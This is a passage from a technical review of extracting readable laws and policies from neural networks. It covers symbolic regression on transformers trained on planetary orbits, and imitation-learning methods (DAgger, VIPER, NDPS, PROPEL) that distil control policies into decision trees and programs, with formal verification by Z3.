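To see what law the orbit network might be using, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force itself. They began with the eight planets of our own solar system, gave the network the true force at 1% of the positions, and found that its forces elsewhere were poor. They then repeated the exercise on 10,000 simulated star-and-planet systems, using only the size of the force. They ran PySR on 1,000 of the network's predictions at a time, with the two true masses and the distance as inputs, and did this for five random samples that they call galaxies. The true law and the formula for the second sample are

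```
Newton:    F ∝ m1·m2 / r²
found:     F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m1))
```

This formula ignores distance, as do two of the other four. The cosine of a cosine always lies between about 0.54 and 1, so the formula's output varies by less than a factor of two, whereas the planets' masses in the simulations ranged over a factor of ten thousand. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues also ran PySR on the predictions of an oracle that estimates the force from the two training examples whose true states are most similar to the input's. PySR recovered Newton's law for all five samples, so the search could find the law when the predictions followed it.

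Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample is too strong. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same pool of unseen systems, so a single function produced all the predictions. The five different formulas suggest that no short expression in m1, m2 and r matches this function closely enough for the search to find it each time. The paper lists the formulas without their errors, so how closely they match the network's predictions is unknown. The results support the conclusion that the predictions do not follow Newton's law, but not that the network contains five other laws.

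The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the oracle receives the masses and the transformer sees only positions. A planet's orbital period reveals the mass of its star, but the planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, which is also why Venus's mass was uncertain in the solar system study. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a new transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. Fine-tuning it gave F ∝ m1/e^r, which includes only one of the masses and falls exponentially with distance instead of as the inverse square. Hidden masses are therefore not the only cause of the failure.

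The researchers ran a smaller test on three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models, so they put the data in the prompt: 450 positions of a planet, with the force given for ten of them. The prompt asked for the missing numbers without mentioning that they were forces. Most of the answers were poor. The July 2025 version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* lists the laws that PySR fitted to them: F ∝ m1 for o3 and Gemini, and F ∝ 1/(m2 − 0.50) for Claude. Because the data covered only five solar systems, and so five pairs of masses, a formula such as F ∝ m1 may do little more than tell the systems apart. The models date from the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

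### Which general biases produce a force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tried to explain the transformer's failure and fix it without building in Newton's laws. They started with the trained network that Vafa's team had released and found a problem in its input. Before training, each of the 7,000 bins gets a random list of numbers, its embedding, so neighbouring bins start out as unrelated as any other two, and the network has to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, a weighted sum fitted to a network's internal numbers, to recover the coordinates from the embeddings, they got an R² of only about 0.86. Plotted from the embeddings, a circular orbit looks like a fuzzy cloud in four clumps.

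Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a good map of space cannot compute distances, let alone an inverse-square force. This argument applies most directly to the embeddings. The network predicted positions very accurately, so its later layers must make up for much of what the input lacks. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a map might exist in some nonlinear form.

In experiments with small transformers trained on sine waves, more data improved the map and more bins made it worse. The fitted relationship implies that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Making the embeddings longer than about eight numbers hardly helped.

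Dropping the bins removes the problem, because the network then receives the coordinates as ordinary numbers and outputs the next position directly. This is regression, whereas choosing a bin is classification. Vafa and colleagues had tried regression and found that it worked worse, and Liu and colleagues explained why. When a network predicts many steps ahead, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors grow. Bins limit this growth by rounding every output to a fixed grid. Without them, the simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to recover from such errors. With a moderate amount of noise, regression beat classification at every data size. With no noise and plenty of data, as in Vafa's experiments, regression could do worse.

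These two changes gave a good predictor of simulated single-planet orbits, but not a Newtonian one. The deciding factor was the context length, the number of past positions the network can see. Newton's law determines the next position from the last two, as this standard approximation for a short time step Δt shows:

```
r(t+Δt)  ≈  2·r(t) − r(t−Δt) + Δt²·a(t)
a(t)     =  −GM·r(t) / |r(t)|³
```

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and only the acceleration bends the path. A network given two positions therefore has to compute something equivalent to the acceleration, but one given a hundred can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

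To find out which the networks did, Liu and colleagues trained linear probes for the force and for the shape of the ellipse (its two axes, plus a vector that gives its orientation and how stretched it is). They report the best R² found in any layer:

| Quantity read out | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

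They call the network in the first column Newtonian and the one in the second Keplerian, and networks with intermediate context lengths fell in between. The Keplerian network made smaller errors over long predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The bias that led a network to learn the force therefore made its long predictions less accurate, and a developer who judged the networks only by their predictions would have chosen the Keplerian one.

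The labels separate the two networks more sharply than the measurements do. Both networks encode both kinds of quantity with an R² of about 0.9 or more, and position and velocity together determine both the ellipse and the force. The task was also easier than the one Vafa's team set. Every star had the same mass, so the force depended only on position, and two past positions already steered the network towards the force. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would cope with situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

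Liu and colleagues also did not extract a formula. They list as a limitation that a linear probe can find the force only if the researcher already knows what to look for, and they suggest adding symbolic regression to search the network's internal numbers for simple laws.

### What the nonsense formulas establish

The studies differ in more than their networks.

| | Lemos and colleagues | Vafa and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
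|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Graph network | Transformer, 109 million weights | Transformers with short or long context |
| Trained to output | Accelerations | Next position, as bins | Next position, as numbers |
| Built in | Newton's second and third laws, forces that add | None of Newton's laws | Noise in training, choice of context length |
| Where they looked | The part that computes the pull | Predictions after fine-tuning | Activity in each layer |
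| Result | Newton's formula | Five unrelated formulas | Force values, no formula |

Lemos's network was trained on accelerations, while the transformers were trained only on positions. More importantly, PySR worked directly on a part of the trained graph network, and the formula it found could be checked against three years of orbits. Vafa's team fine-tuned the trained transformer before searching for a formula. A correct formula would have been good evidence that every step worked, but a nonsensical one doesn't show which step failed. The oracle rules out the search as the cause and, with the reservation about masses, the data, but it doesn't test the fine-tuning.

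One explanation is that the transformer never learned anything from which a force could be derived. The poor map in its embeddings and the second failure with two comparable bodies suggest this. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an opinion article, takes this view and describes the network as a patchwork of heuristics that could never send a rocket to the moon. That description fits how the network behaved after fine-tuning, but it goes beyond the evidence about what the network contained before.

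The knowledge could also exist in another form. From the size of an ellipse and the time a planet takes to go round it, Kepler's third law gives the star's mass, and the force follows:

```
GM  =  4π²·(half the long axis)³ / (orbital period)²
F   =  GM·m / r²
```

A network that stored ellipses would therefore have everything it needed except the planet's mass m, which it could get from the two known force values in each test system. But it would have to learn to convert ellipses to forces during fine-tuning, and PySR could return nonsense if the network learned this badly. Liu and colleagues found ellipses in their own networks, which makes this explanation plausible. They did not look for ellipses in the transformer that Vafa's team trained, and its poor map of space might have prevented it from storing accurate ones.

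Fine-tuning changes the weights that the experiment is meant to examine, so it may have failed to reach the knowledge or even damaged it. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), subtitled "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics", takes up this possibility. The test on language models supports the milder concern that a nonsense formula doesn't prove that a system hasn't learned the law. All three models can state Newton's law when asked, yet the formulas fitted to their answers were nonsense. In Othello, increasing fine-tuning from 10 to 500 steps changed the transformer's probe scores by about 0.06 or less, which is evidence against the fine-tuning having been too short. Vafa and colleagues report no such check for orbits.

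Researchers can test what a network uses without fine-tuning it, by editing its internal numbers and checking how its predictions change. IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, describes a transformer trained on oscillators whose internal numbers encode the matrix exponential, which carries a linear system forward in time. When the researchers altered the encoding by hand, the predictions moved in the direction the formula implied. This shows that the network uses the quantity, which a linear probe alone can't show. Nobody has reported the same experiment on the force or the ellipses in the orbit networks.

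Vafa and his co-authors answer much of this by saying that they were asking what the network uses, not what it stores. They note in their paper that a probe can read several different quantities out of the same network without showing which one the network relies on. In a thread on the study, Vafa (2025) granted that for orbits alone Newton's laws add little to Kepler's, but he distinguished predictions from world models: "Predictions apply to one task. World models generalize to many". By that standard, a network that represents orbits as accurate ellipses still fails, because it can't apply what it has to forces. On the broader prospects, he said in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

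The definition is reasonable for judging whether a network will be useful on new problems. But someone who wants to extract a law also cares what the network stores, because a good ellipse formula would be worth having even if the network couldn't turn it into a force. The most helpful experiment would be a control with a network already known to encode the force, and Liu's Newtonian transformer is the obvious candidate. If fine-tuning it and running PySR on its predictions gave the inverse-square law, the nonsense from Vafa's transformer would be much stronger evidence that the law was missing there. If the result were nonsense again, the procedure would be at fault.

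## Decision trees from game-playing and control policies

The transformers in the orbit experiments predicted a planet's path without affecting it, but a policy affects its own future inputs because every action changes the state of the game or machine it controls. This makes a policy harder to copy than a classifier, such as the heart-disease network from which Craven and Shavlik extracted a tree. If their tree misclassified one patient, the mistake had no effect on the next patient's record. If a copied driving policy steers slightly wrong, the car may end up somewhere the original policy never reached. The copy has no training examples for that situation, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

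### How errors compound

The simplest way to copy a policy is behaviour cloning, which means running the teacher, recording its states and actions, and fitting a surrogate to the record. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how small errors in the copy can lead to large losses. Suppose an episode lasts T steps, the loss at each step is at most 1, and the copy picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can affect every step after it, so the extra loss can reach T²ε. With T = 200 and ε = 0.001, a classifier would make 0.2 mistakes on average over 200 separate cases, but the copied policy could lose up to 40 points. In some problems the loss does grow with the square of T.

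Ross and colleagues showed the effect in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A simple controller learned from a person's driving to steer using the screen image. More laps of training data did not reduce the number of falls, because the person drove nearly the same good lap every time and never demonstrated a recovery. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, and the controller trained to imitate it often got stuck right up against one.

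Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Run the teacher, record the states and its actions, and fit a first copy.
2. Run the copy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and fit a new copy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the copy that does best in validation.

After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the kart stopped falling off the track. The method requires a teacher that can give an action for any state, which is tedious for a human expert but takes almost no effort when the teacher is a trained network.

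DAgger's guarantee depends on u, the most points a single wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The copy then scores at most about u·T·ε points below the teacher, where ε is now the copy's error rate on the states it reaches itself. In the 200-step example, if the teacher can always recover with a loss of at most 5 points, the bound is 1 point instead of 40. If one mistake can forfeit the whole episode, u is 200 and the bound is 40 again.

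*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) later proved that in the worst case no method can avoid this quadratic growth, even if it can question the teacher. DAgger does better when mistakes are recoverable, as *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) summarises. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) raises the possibility that DAgger's practical benefits come partly from something other than the length of the task. In practice, DAgger usually works better than behaviour cloning, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard method for reducing compounding errors. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distilled trained networks into about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny networks. On classic control problems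 and simulated robots, the policies distilled with DAgger earned higher rewards than those from behaviour cloning.

### VIPER

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) wanted tree policies because software can check a tree much more easily than a network. DAgger produced trees that were much larger than necessary because it counts every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. As a result, many of the tree's tests cover states where the choice of action hardly matters.

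Many trained policies come with information about which states matter. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the teacher afterward. V(s) is the expected total reward from following the teacher from s onward. The difference V(s) − min_a Q(s,a) is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action in s. In Pong, this difference is small while the ball is flying away from the paddle and large just before it arrives.

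Their algorithm, VIPER, adds this weight to DAgger:

1. Start with the teacher as the current policy.
2. Run the current policy for a number of episodes and record the states.
3. Label each state with the teacher's action and add it to the pool of examples.
4. Draw a new training set from the pool, choosing each example with a probability proportional to V(s) − min_a Q(s,a).
5. Fit a decision tree to the new set and make it the current policy.
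6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, then keep the tree that performs best in validation.

For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten episodes each. The weights only affect how often an example appears in the training set, so an ordinary tree-learning program can fit the tree without modification. For networks that output action probabilities but no Q-values, VIPER substitutes the logarithm of each probability, so the weight is large where the network gives some action a very low probability. This weight measures the network's confidence, which may not match the reward at stake.

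### The bound

Bastani and colleagues proved a guarantee for the weighted version of DAgger on which VIPER rests. With constants and logarithms left out, the two bounds are:

```
DAgger:         extra cost  ≤  u · T · (average error)
weighted form:  extra cost  ≤  T · (average of weight × error)
```

DAgger's bound multiplies every error by u, the stake in the worst state, whereas the weighted bound multiplies each error by the stake in the state where it occurs. Suppose that an episode has 200 steps, that a mistake loses 200 reward in a few critical states and 2 everywhere else, and that a tree errs in 1% of states, none of them critical. DAgger's bound is 200 × 200 × 0.01 = 400, which is useless because an episode's total reward is only 200. The weighted bound is 200 × 2 × 0.01 = 4. If all the errors were in critical states, both bounds would be 400.

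The guarantee does not extend to the trees. It requires a convex loss, which has no poor local minima where a learner could get stuck, and Bastani and colleagues point out that decision trees have no such loss. It also requires a number of rounds that grows at least with the square of the episode length, far more than 80. VIPER is therefore a heuristic motivated by the theory, and the case for it depends on its results.

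### A copy that disagrees and still wins

Bastani and colleagues also constructed a small game in which counting disagreements picks the wrong policy. A parameter k sets its size. With k = 9, the player starts at 0 in a row of positions from −9 to 9, and the time limit T is 30 steps. The actions are left, right and down. Moving down from position −8 leads to a prize of 30. Reaching position 9 earns a slightly smaller prize, say 29.5, and position −9 earns nothing. The game ends after either prize, or when the player steps off the left end.

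The teacher is the best policy, which goes left from every position between −7 and 8 and down at −8. Suppose the only available copies are "always left" and "always right". Each finishes the game in ten moves.

| Policy | Moves that differ from the teacher's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0 of 10 | 30 |
| Always left | 1 of 10 | 0 |
| Always right | 9 of 10 | 29.5 |

"Always left" follows the teacher until position −8, where it fails to turn and walks off the end. "Always right" disagrees with the teacher at every position from 0 to 8 and agrees only at 9. A method that minimises disagreements therefore chooses "always left", which earns no reward. If each disagreement is instead weighted by the reward it loses, "always left" loses 30 and "always right" loses 0.5, so the method chooses "always right", the better policy.

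The example supports using that exact loss, but VIPER's weight is only an upper limit on it, because it assumes the worst action regardless of which one the copy took. In the paper's definition of the game, an unavailable move ends the game with no reward, and "down" is unavailable everywhere except at −8. The worst action therefore loses 30 at every position from −8 to 8. Under VIPER's weights, the single disagreement of "always left" counts 30 and the nine of "always right" count 270, which again favours "always left", the wrong policy. If the weight is computed from available moves only, the totals are 30 and 0.5, which favours "always right". So the weighting can mislead whenever one action is disastrous nearly everywhere.

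### Perfect scores on symbolic inputs

On three tasks, the extracted trees matched their teachers' perfect scores. The tree sizes below include both tests and leaves, so a tree of 769 nodes has 384 tests and 385 leaves.

| Task | Teacher's return | Tree's return | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Toy Pong (a ball, one paddle and walls) | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Cart-pole (balance a pole on a moving cart) | 200 | 200 | 3 |
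| Half-cheetah (make a simulated robot run) | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

On Atari Pong, DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, about ten times as many as VIPER. For a score of 20, DAgger needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER needed 127. For a drawn game, DAgger needed 127 and VIPER needed 31. Bastani and colleagues think VIPER's trees are smaller because the weighting makes them accurate in the critical states first.

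The Pong trees took as input the position and velocity of the ball and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the player's own paddle, whereas their teacher, a deep Q-network, read the raw image. Someone had to write a routine to extract these quantities from the pixels, so the tree replaces only the part of the network that decides what to do with them and does not explain how the network finds the ball. Bastani and colleagues consider this restriction reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most proofs about a controller need a model of its surroundings in the same quantities anyway. Their argument holds for a robot arm with sensors on its joints, but it is less helpful for a system whose main difficulty is recognising what is in front of it.

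Larger games remain hard even with named inputs. Kohler and colleagues used versions of Atari games that supply the objects on screen as a list of numbers. Some of their small policies solved Pong, which has 20 numbers, but none solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180. The number of inputs was also the best predictor of how long a good policy takes to compute an action.

### A proof and a counterexample

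In the toy Pong game, a ball bounces without friction around a box 30 units wide and 20 high, with a paddle 8 units long at the bottom. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the tree never misses the ball, from any of the infinitely many starting states they allowed. They reduced this to proving that a ball starting in the upper half of the box returns to the upper half within 40 steps. If this is true, it applies again to the state in which the ball returns, so the game never ends.

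A tree makes the claim checkable because each leaf covers a box-shaped region of states and gives one fixed action, and the ball and paddle move in straight lines between bounces. The game and tree together therefore split into pieces in which the next state is a linear function of the current one. Bastani and colleagues wrote these pieces as one long logical formula and used Z3, a solver for such formulas, to search for a starting state that violates the claim.

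Z3 found a fault in the tree. When the ball starts near the edge of the box, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The tree had averaged a perfect 250 over 50 games, so ordinary testing had not revealed the fault. The original network handled that starting state correctly, which means the extraction introduced the error. Bastani and colleagues add that they can't know whether the network has other faults.

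They then repaired the system in two ways, by adding a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the troublesome region, and by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. After either change, Z3 proved in less than five seconds that no losing state remains. The first repair would have been difficult to make in the network, because no single weight controls what it does in one region of states.

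The cart-pole proofs are more limited. Z3 confirmed that the pole stays up for ten time steps of a 200-step episode, in a simplified model with linear physics. Bastani and colleagues also asked whether the cart-pole controllers were stable, meaning that the pole returns to upright after a small disturbance. Neither the network nor its tree was stable. Both still had perfect scores because the reward only required the pole not to fall. To get a stable tree, they trained one to imitate a conventional controller from engineering theory that came with a stability guarantee, instead of the network. The resulting tree had a single test and a linear formula at each leaf. They proved it stable for a small region around upright, using a close polynomial approximation of the physics.

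They also compared how long it takes to check, for a tree and for a network, how far a Pong state can shift before the policy changes its action. For the tree, this took under three seconds at each of five random states. For a network trained on the same symbolic inputs, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the states and timed out after an hour at the fifth.

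### Later tests of VIPER

Other researchers have had mixed results with VIPER. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), which mainly presents a way to train trees without a teacher, notes that the original perfect score came from an easier version of cart-pole that ends after 200 steps. On the 500-step version, VIPER's trees with at most eight tests in a row averaged 480, and trees from a method close to plain DAgger averaged 476. On lunar lander, where the policy must land a small spacecraft, VIPER averaged −169 and the DAgger-like method averaged −150, while the network scored 241. VIPER's weighting made no useful difference on either task.

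Much of the shortfall on lunar lander may come from the limit on tree depth. Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, raised the limit step by step and found that VIPER's results on this task kept improving up to a depth of 20, where the best trees scored around 215. Scores also differ between studies. *DiPRL* (2026) reports 164 for VIPER on lunar lander. On the grid puzzle DoorKey, it reports 0.55 for VIPER and 0.97 for the network, while *Mitigating Information Loss* reports 0.963 for both. The two papers may have used different puzzle sizes or tree sizes.

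The weighting seems to help most in Atari games. In Kohler and colleagues' experiments, the weighted method gave the best copies on the object-based games, although on average they still fell short of their teachers. That fits the Pong result, since Pong has long stretches in which no action matters much. In cart-pole, the pole is always close to falling, so there are fewer unimportant states to ignore. Individual trees can still beat their teachers, as *ReShap* (2026) found with a tree for Ms. Pac-Man.

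*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to teams of agents. It grows one tree for each agent, all together and level by level, and uses predictions of what the other agents' trees would do to decide which examples to learn from.

### Can anyone read the trees?

Bastani and colleagues chose trees because machines can check them, but a tree that Z3 can check in seconds may still be too long for a person to check. The tree that plays Pong perfectly has 384 tests. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), which verified controllers for several cooperating agents, used trees with about 1,800 tests for each agent.

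To find out what a tree does in one situation, a person follows a single path from top to bottom, which takes at most 16 tests in the Pong tree. To understand what it does in general, a person has to read the whole tree. Kohler and colleagues estimated the difficulty of both tasks without human readers. They rewrote every policy as plain Python with one calculation after another, then measured the time needed to compute an action and the size of the program. Trees were faster than networks with similar numbers of parameters, because only one path runs at a time, but a tree's program could be longer than a small network's. A tree gave the best balance of return and simplicity on Pong, and a small network did on lunar lander.

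Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with a large extracted tree and try to shrink it. Their most successful method works as follows:

1. Run the tree in its environment and count how often the policy passes through each node.
2. Remove a batch of the nodes with the fewest visits.
3. Merge any test whose two outcomes now lead to the same action.
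4. Run the smaller tree and measure its return.
5. If the return is high enough, keep the edit and record it. If not, undo it, split the batch in half and try each half separately.

Step 4 is necessary because some nodes that the policy rarely visits are essential, such as those that handle an emergency. VIPER addresses the same problem with its weighting when it builds the tree. A smaller tree's return is "high enough" if it is within an allowed drop of the last accepted tree's return and no lower than a fixed floor. With a starting return of 200, an allowed drop of 10 per edit and a floor of 140, the first smaller tree must earn at least 190. If it earns 192, the next must earn at least 182, and no tree may earn less than 140. The record of accepted edits shows the loss from each removal, but many small losses can add up to a large one.

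The results for the version of lunar lander with continuous controls show how much there is to remove:

| Leaves | Average return | Share of teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves is 1/32 the size of the original and still earns more than 200 points, the usual threshold for solving the task. It also beats the tree with 126 leaves. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning sometimes improves a tree by removing overfitted branches. Chance could also explain the improvement, because returns vary between episodes by about 90 to 160 points, and picking the best tree from a long series tends to select one that scored well by luck. On cart-pole, the last pruning step reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without loss.

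Pruning can't fix a tree that copied its teacher badly. On half-cheetah, the tree with up to 1,024 leaves scored 5,023 against the teacher's 8,898, and on a simulated walking robot it scored 1,815 against 3,917. Ringer and Tokic also acknowledge that the number of leaves may be a poor measure of how readable a tree is. *ReShap* tested readability directly by asking 50 participants to work out a tree's action in a given situation, but Ringer and Tokic did not run such a test.

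### Better inputs for smaller trees

Some trees are large because of what each test can express. An ordinary tree compares one input at a time with a threshold, so it can only draw boundaries parallel to the axes. Vasic and colleagues illustrate this with a square grid that has exits on the left and right, where the best policy goes left below the diagonal and right above it. The tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase, which takes 9 nodes on a 5 × 5 grid and 21 on a 10 × 10 grid. A single test on a weighted sum of the two coordinates does the job on a grid of any size. For cart-pole, their method produced a policy with only one test:

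```
if 2.18·(cart position) + 7.22·(cart velocity)
   + 20.64·(pole angle) + 25.33·(pole's angular velocity) > −1:  push right
else:                                                          push left
```

This policy chose the same action as its teacher more than 99% of the time, compared with 97% for the best VIPER tree, which was six tests deep. The policy is short, but understanding it takes some physics. The pole terms simply move the cart in the direction the pole is falling. The cart terms are less obvious. They push a cart that is too far right even further right, which tips the pole to the left, and the cart then comes back towards the centre as it follows the pole.

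In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) keep the simple tests and instead put the weighted sum into the inputs. Their task uses a similar pole on a cart, but the teacher can apply any force between −3 and 3. They give the tree an extra input called pole urgency, which is the pole's angle plus a constant times its angular velocity. Engineers have long used this combination in conventional controllers because it indicates where the pole is heading. One threshold on pole urgency draws a diagonal boundary that would otherwise take many tests.

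Al-Tamari and Kadour also dealt with compounding errors differently from DAgger. They added random noise to the teacher's actions while collecting data, so the data included the teacher's recoveries from the resulting errors. The resulting tree, which makes at most seven tests per decision, balanced the pole for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes. They credit the extra input with keeping the tree shallow but report no comparison with a tree that lacks it.

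The tree matched the teacher's return but behaved differently. The network applies a smoothly varying force and holds the pole almost still. Each leaf of the tree gives one fixed force, so the tree keeps switching between pushes in opposite directions and the pole swings from side to side. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that this chattering could wear out real machinery, and they suggest smoothing the output. They also say that the swings prove the system is stable, but the paper reports swings of about 0.5 radians each way and says an episode fails at 0.209 radians. At least one of those figures must be wrong, and in any case 50 simulated episodes cannot prove stability. The faulty toy Pong tree also had a perfect score over 50 games before Z3 found the state in which it loses.

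## Short programs from driving and control policies

The tree that balanced a pole kept switching between fixed pushes because each leaf could give only one force. A program can have a formula at the end of each branch, so its output can vary smoothly, and it can also use past sensor readings. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues extracted programs of this kind from networks that drive a simulated racing car.

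### A policy written as a program

The programs build on the PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, a standard engineering device. It computes the error, which is the difference between a sensor reading and a target. Its output is the sum of a term proportional to the current error, a term proportional to the sum of recent errors, and a term that depends on how fast the reading is changing.

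A person first writes a sketch, a grammar that limits which programs the search may consider. In plain notation, the sketch for the racing car is

```
program     =  controller,  or  if condition then program else program
condition   =  weighted sum of the latest sensor readings > 0
               (several can be joined with "and" / "or")
controller  =  c1·(target − reading) + c2·(sum of recent errors)
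               + c3·(previous reading − latest reading)
```

The search has to fill in the conditions, the sensors, the targets and the constants. For acceleration, it found this program:

```
if −0.001 < track position < 0.001:  target = 0.44
else:                                target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97·(target − rpm)
             + 0.01·(sum of the last five errors)
             + 48.79·(previous rpm − rpm)
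```

The program uses two of the car's 29 sensors, its position across the track and its engine speed (rpm, on a scale from 0 to 1). If the car is off the centre line and the engine speed is steady at 0.38, it is 0.02 below its target, so the command is about 0.08, a gentle push towards the target. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.37 to 0.38, the last term contributes −0.49 and the command drops to about −0.41. The program therefore mostly damps sudden changes in engine speed. The condition hardly matters, because track position normally lies between −1 and 1 and the higher target applies only in a strip a thousandth as wide as that range.

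### Neurally directed program search

Searching directly for the program with the highest reward works badly, because a small change to a program can change its reward abruptly. Verma and colleagues instead score candidates by how closely they imitate a trained network. Their method, neurally directed program search (NDPS), works as follows:

1. Train a network to drive, let it complete a lap, and record the sensor histories and its actions.
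2. Generate a pool of programs that fit the sketch and behave like the network. Drive each one and start from the program with the highest reward.
3. Drive a lap with the current program, ask the network what it would have done at each moment, and add these examples to the record.
4. List programs with a similar structure, shortest first, and tune their constants. Adopt the one whose actions differ least from the network's over the whole record.
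5. Measure the new program's reward. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the reward stops improving.

Step 3 is DAgger's remedy for compounding errors. With either step 3 or the sketch removed, the search found no program within twelve hours that could finish a lap on either training track. Without the network, the search found a program that lapped the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, in 2:07, about twice the NDPS program's time, but it found none for the harder track, Aalborg.

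| Track | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 0:54.27 | 1:01.56 |
| CG track 2 (unseen) | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:40.57 |
| E-Road (unseen) | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:51.59 |
| Aalborg (training) | 1:49.66 | 2:38.87 |
| Alpine 2 (unseen) | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:16.68 |
| Ruudskogen (unseen) | crashed after 3,232 m | 3:19.77 |

The program was 13% slower than the network on one training track and 45% slower on the other, but it finished all four unseen tracks, while the network finished none. It also steered more smoothly. When the researchers blocked the engine-speed and position sensors half the time on CG-Speedway-1, the program drove 1,976 m before crashing and the network drove 21 m, even though the program depends on those two sensors.

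Verification software proved two properties of the acceleration program. If six consecutive changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The command always stays between −54.53 and 53.03, but this bound is of little use because the simulator cuts off extreme commands. Neither property guarantees that the car stays on the road.

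### PROPEL

NDPS extracts a program once from a finished network, so a bad network gives a bad program. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, present PROPEL, which goes back and forth between the two:

1. Start with a simple program.
2. Hold the program fixed and train a network to correct it. The car's action is the program's output plus a small multiple of the network's output.
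3. Extract a new program that imitates the corrected driver, again collecting examples from the states the new program reaches.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Ordinary training can improve the network because its output changes smoothly with its weights, which is often not true of a program. Extraction then turns the improved network back into a readable program. Under simplifying assumptions, including a convex cost, Verma and colleagues prove that extraction errors do not accumulate over the rounds.

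They trained on five tracks with 25 random starts each. Each entry below gives the median lap time in seconds, followed by the share of runs that crashed. "Crash" means that more than half of the runs crashed.

| Track | Network alone | NDPS | PROPEL, from a hand-written controller | PROPEL, from the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 78.8 / 24% | 108.3 / 24% | 93.7 / 4% | 97.8 / 12% |
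| E-Road | 89.7 / 28% | 126.8 / 28% | 119.2 / 4% | 108.1 / 8% |
| Aalborg | 101.1 / 40% | 163.3 / 40% | 147.3 / 12% | 140.5 / 48% |
| Ruudskogen | crash / 68% | crash / 68% | 124.6 / 16% | crash / 68% |
| Alpine-2 | crash / 92% | crash / 92% | 256.6 / 16% | crash / 92% |

The hand-written controller never crashed but was very slow, taking 313 seconds on G-Track. Repeated rounds of PROPEL cut that to 94 seconds, and PROPEL's programs were faster than those from NDPS on every track where both finished. On the two hardest tracks, PROPEL succeeded when it started from the hand-written controller but failed when it started from the trained network, which also failed there.

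This makes PROPEL hard to classify. Each round includes an extraction with a teacher and a surrogate, but the teacher is a modified version of the previous program. The aim is no longer fidelity to an original network, and if the first program is hand-written, there is no such network. PROPEL is therefore a way to obtain a good readable driver, and someone who needs to know what an existing network does would have to use a method like NDPS. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) also gives up strict fidelity, but it starts from a frozen network. It recovers rules in the logic language Prolog from the network, then edits them and keeps only the edits that raise the return, so the finished rules may differ from the network by design.

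### Congestion control on the internet

Speed is a practical reason for replacing a neural network with a program. Computers that send data over the internet must keep adjusting their sending rate, because an overloaded link drops the excess data. The sender has to infer congestion from delays and losses, and it must decide quickly, often with the limited resources of an operating system's kernel. Aurora, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, does this job well but slowly.

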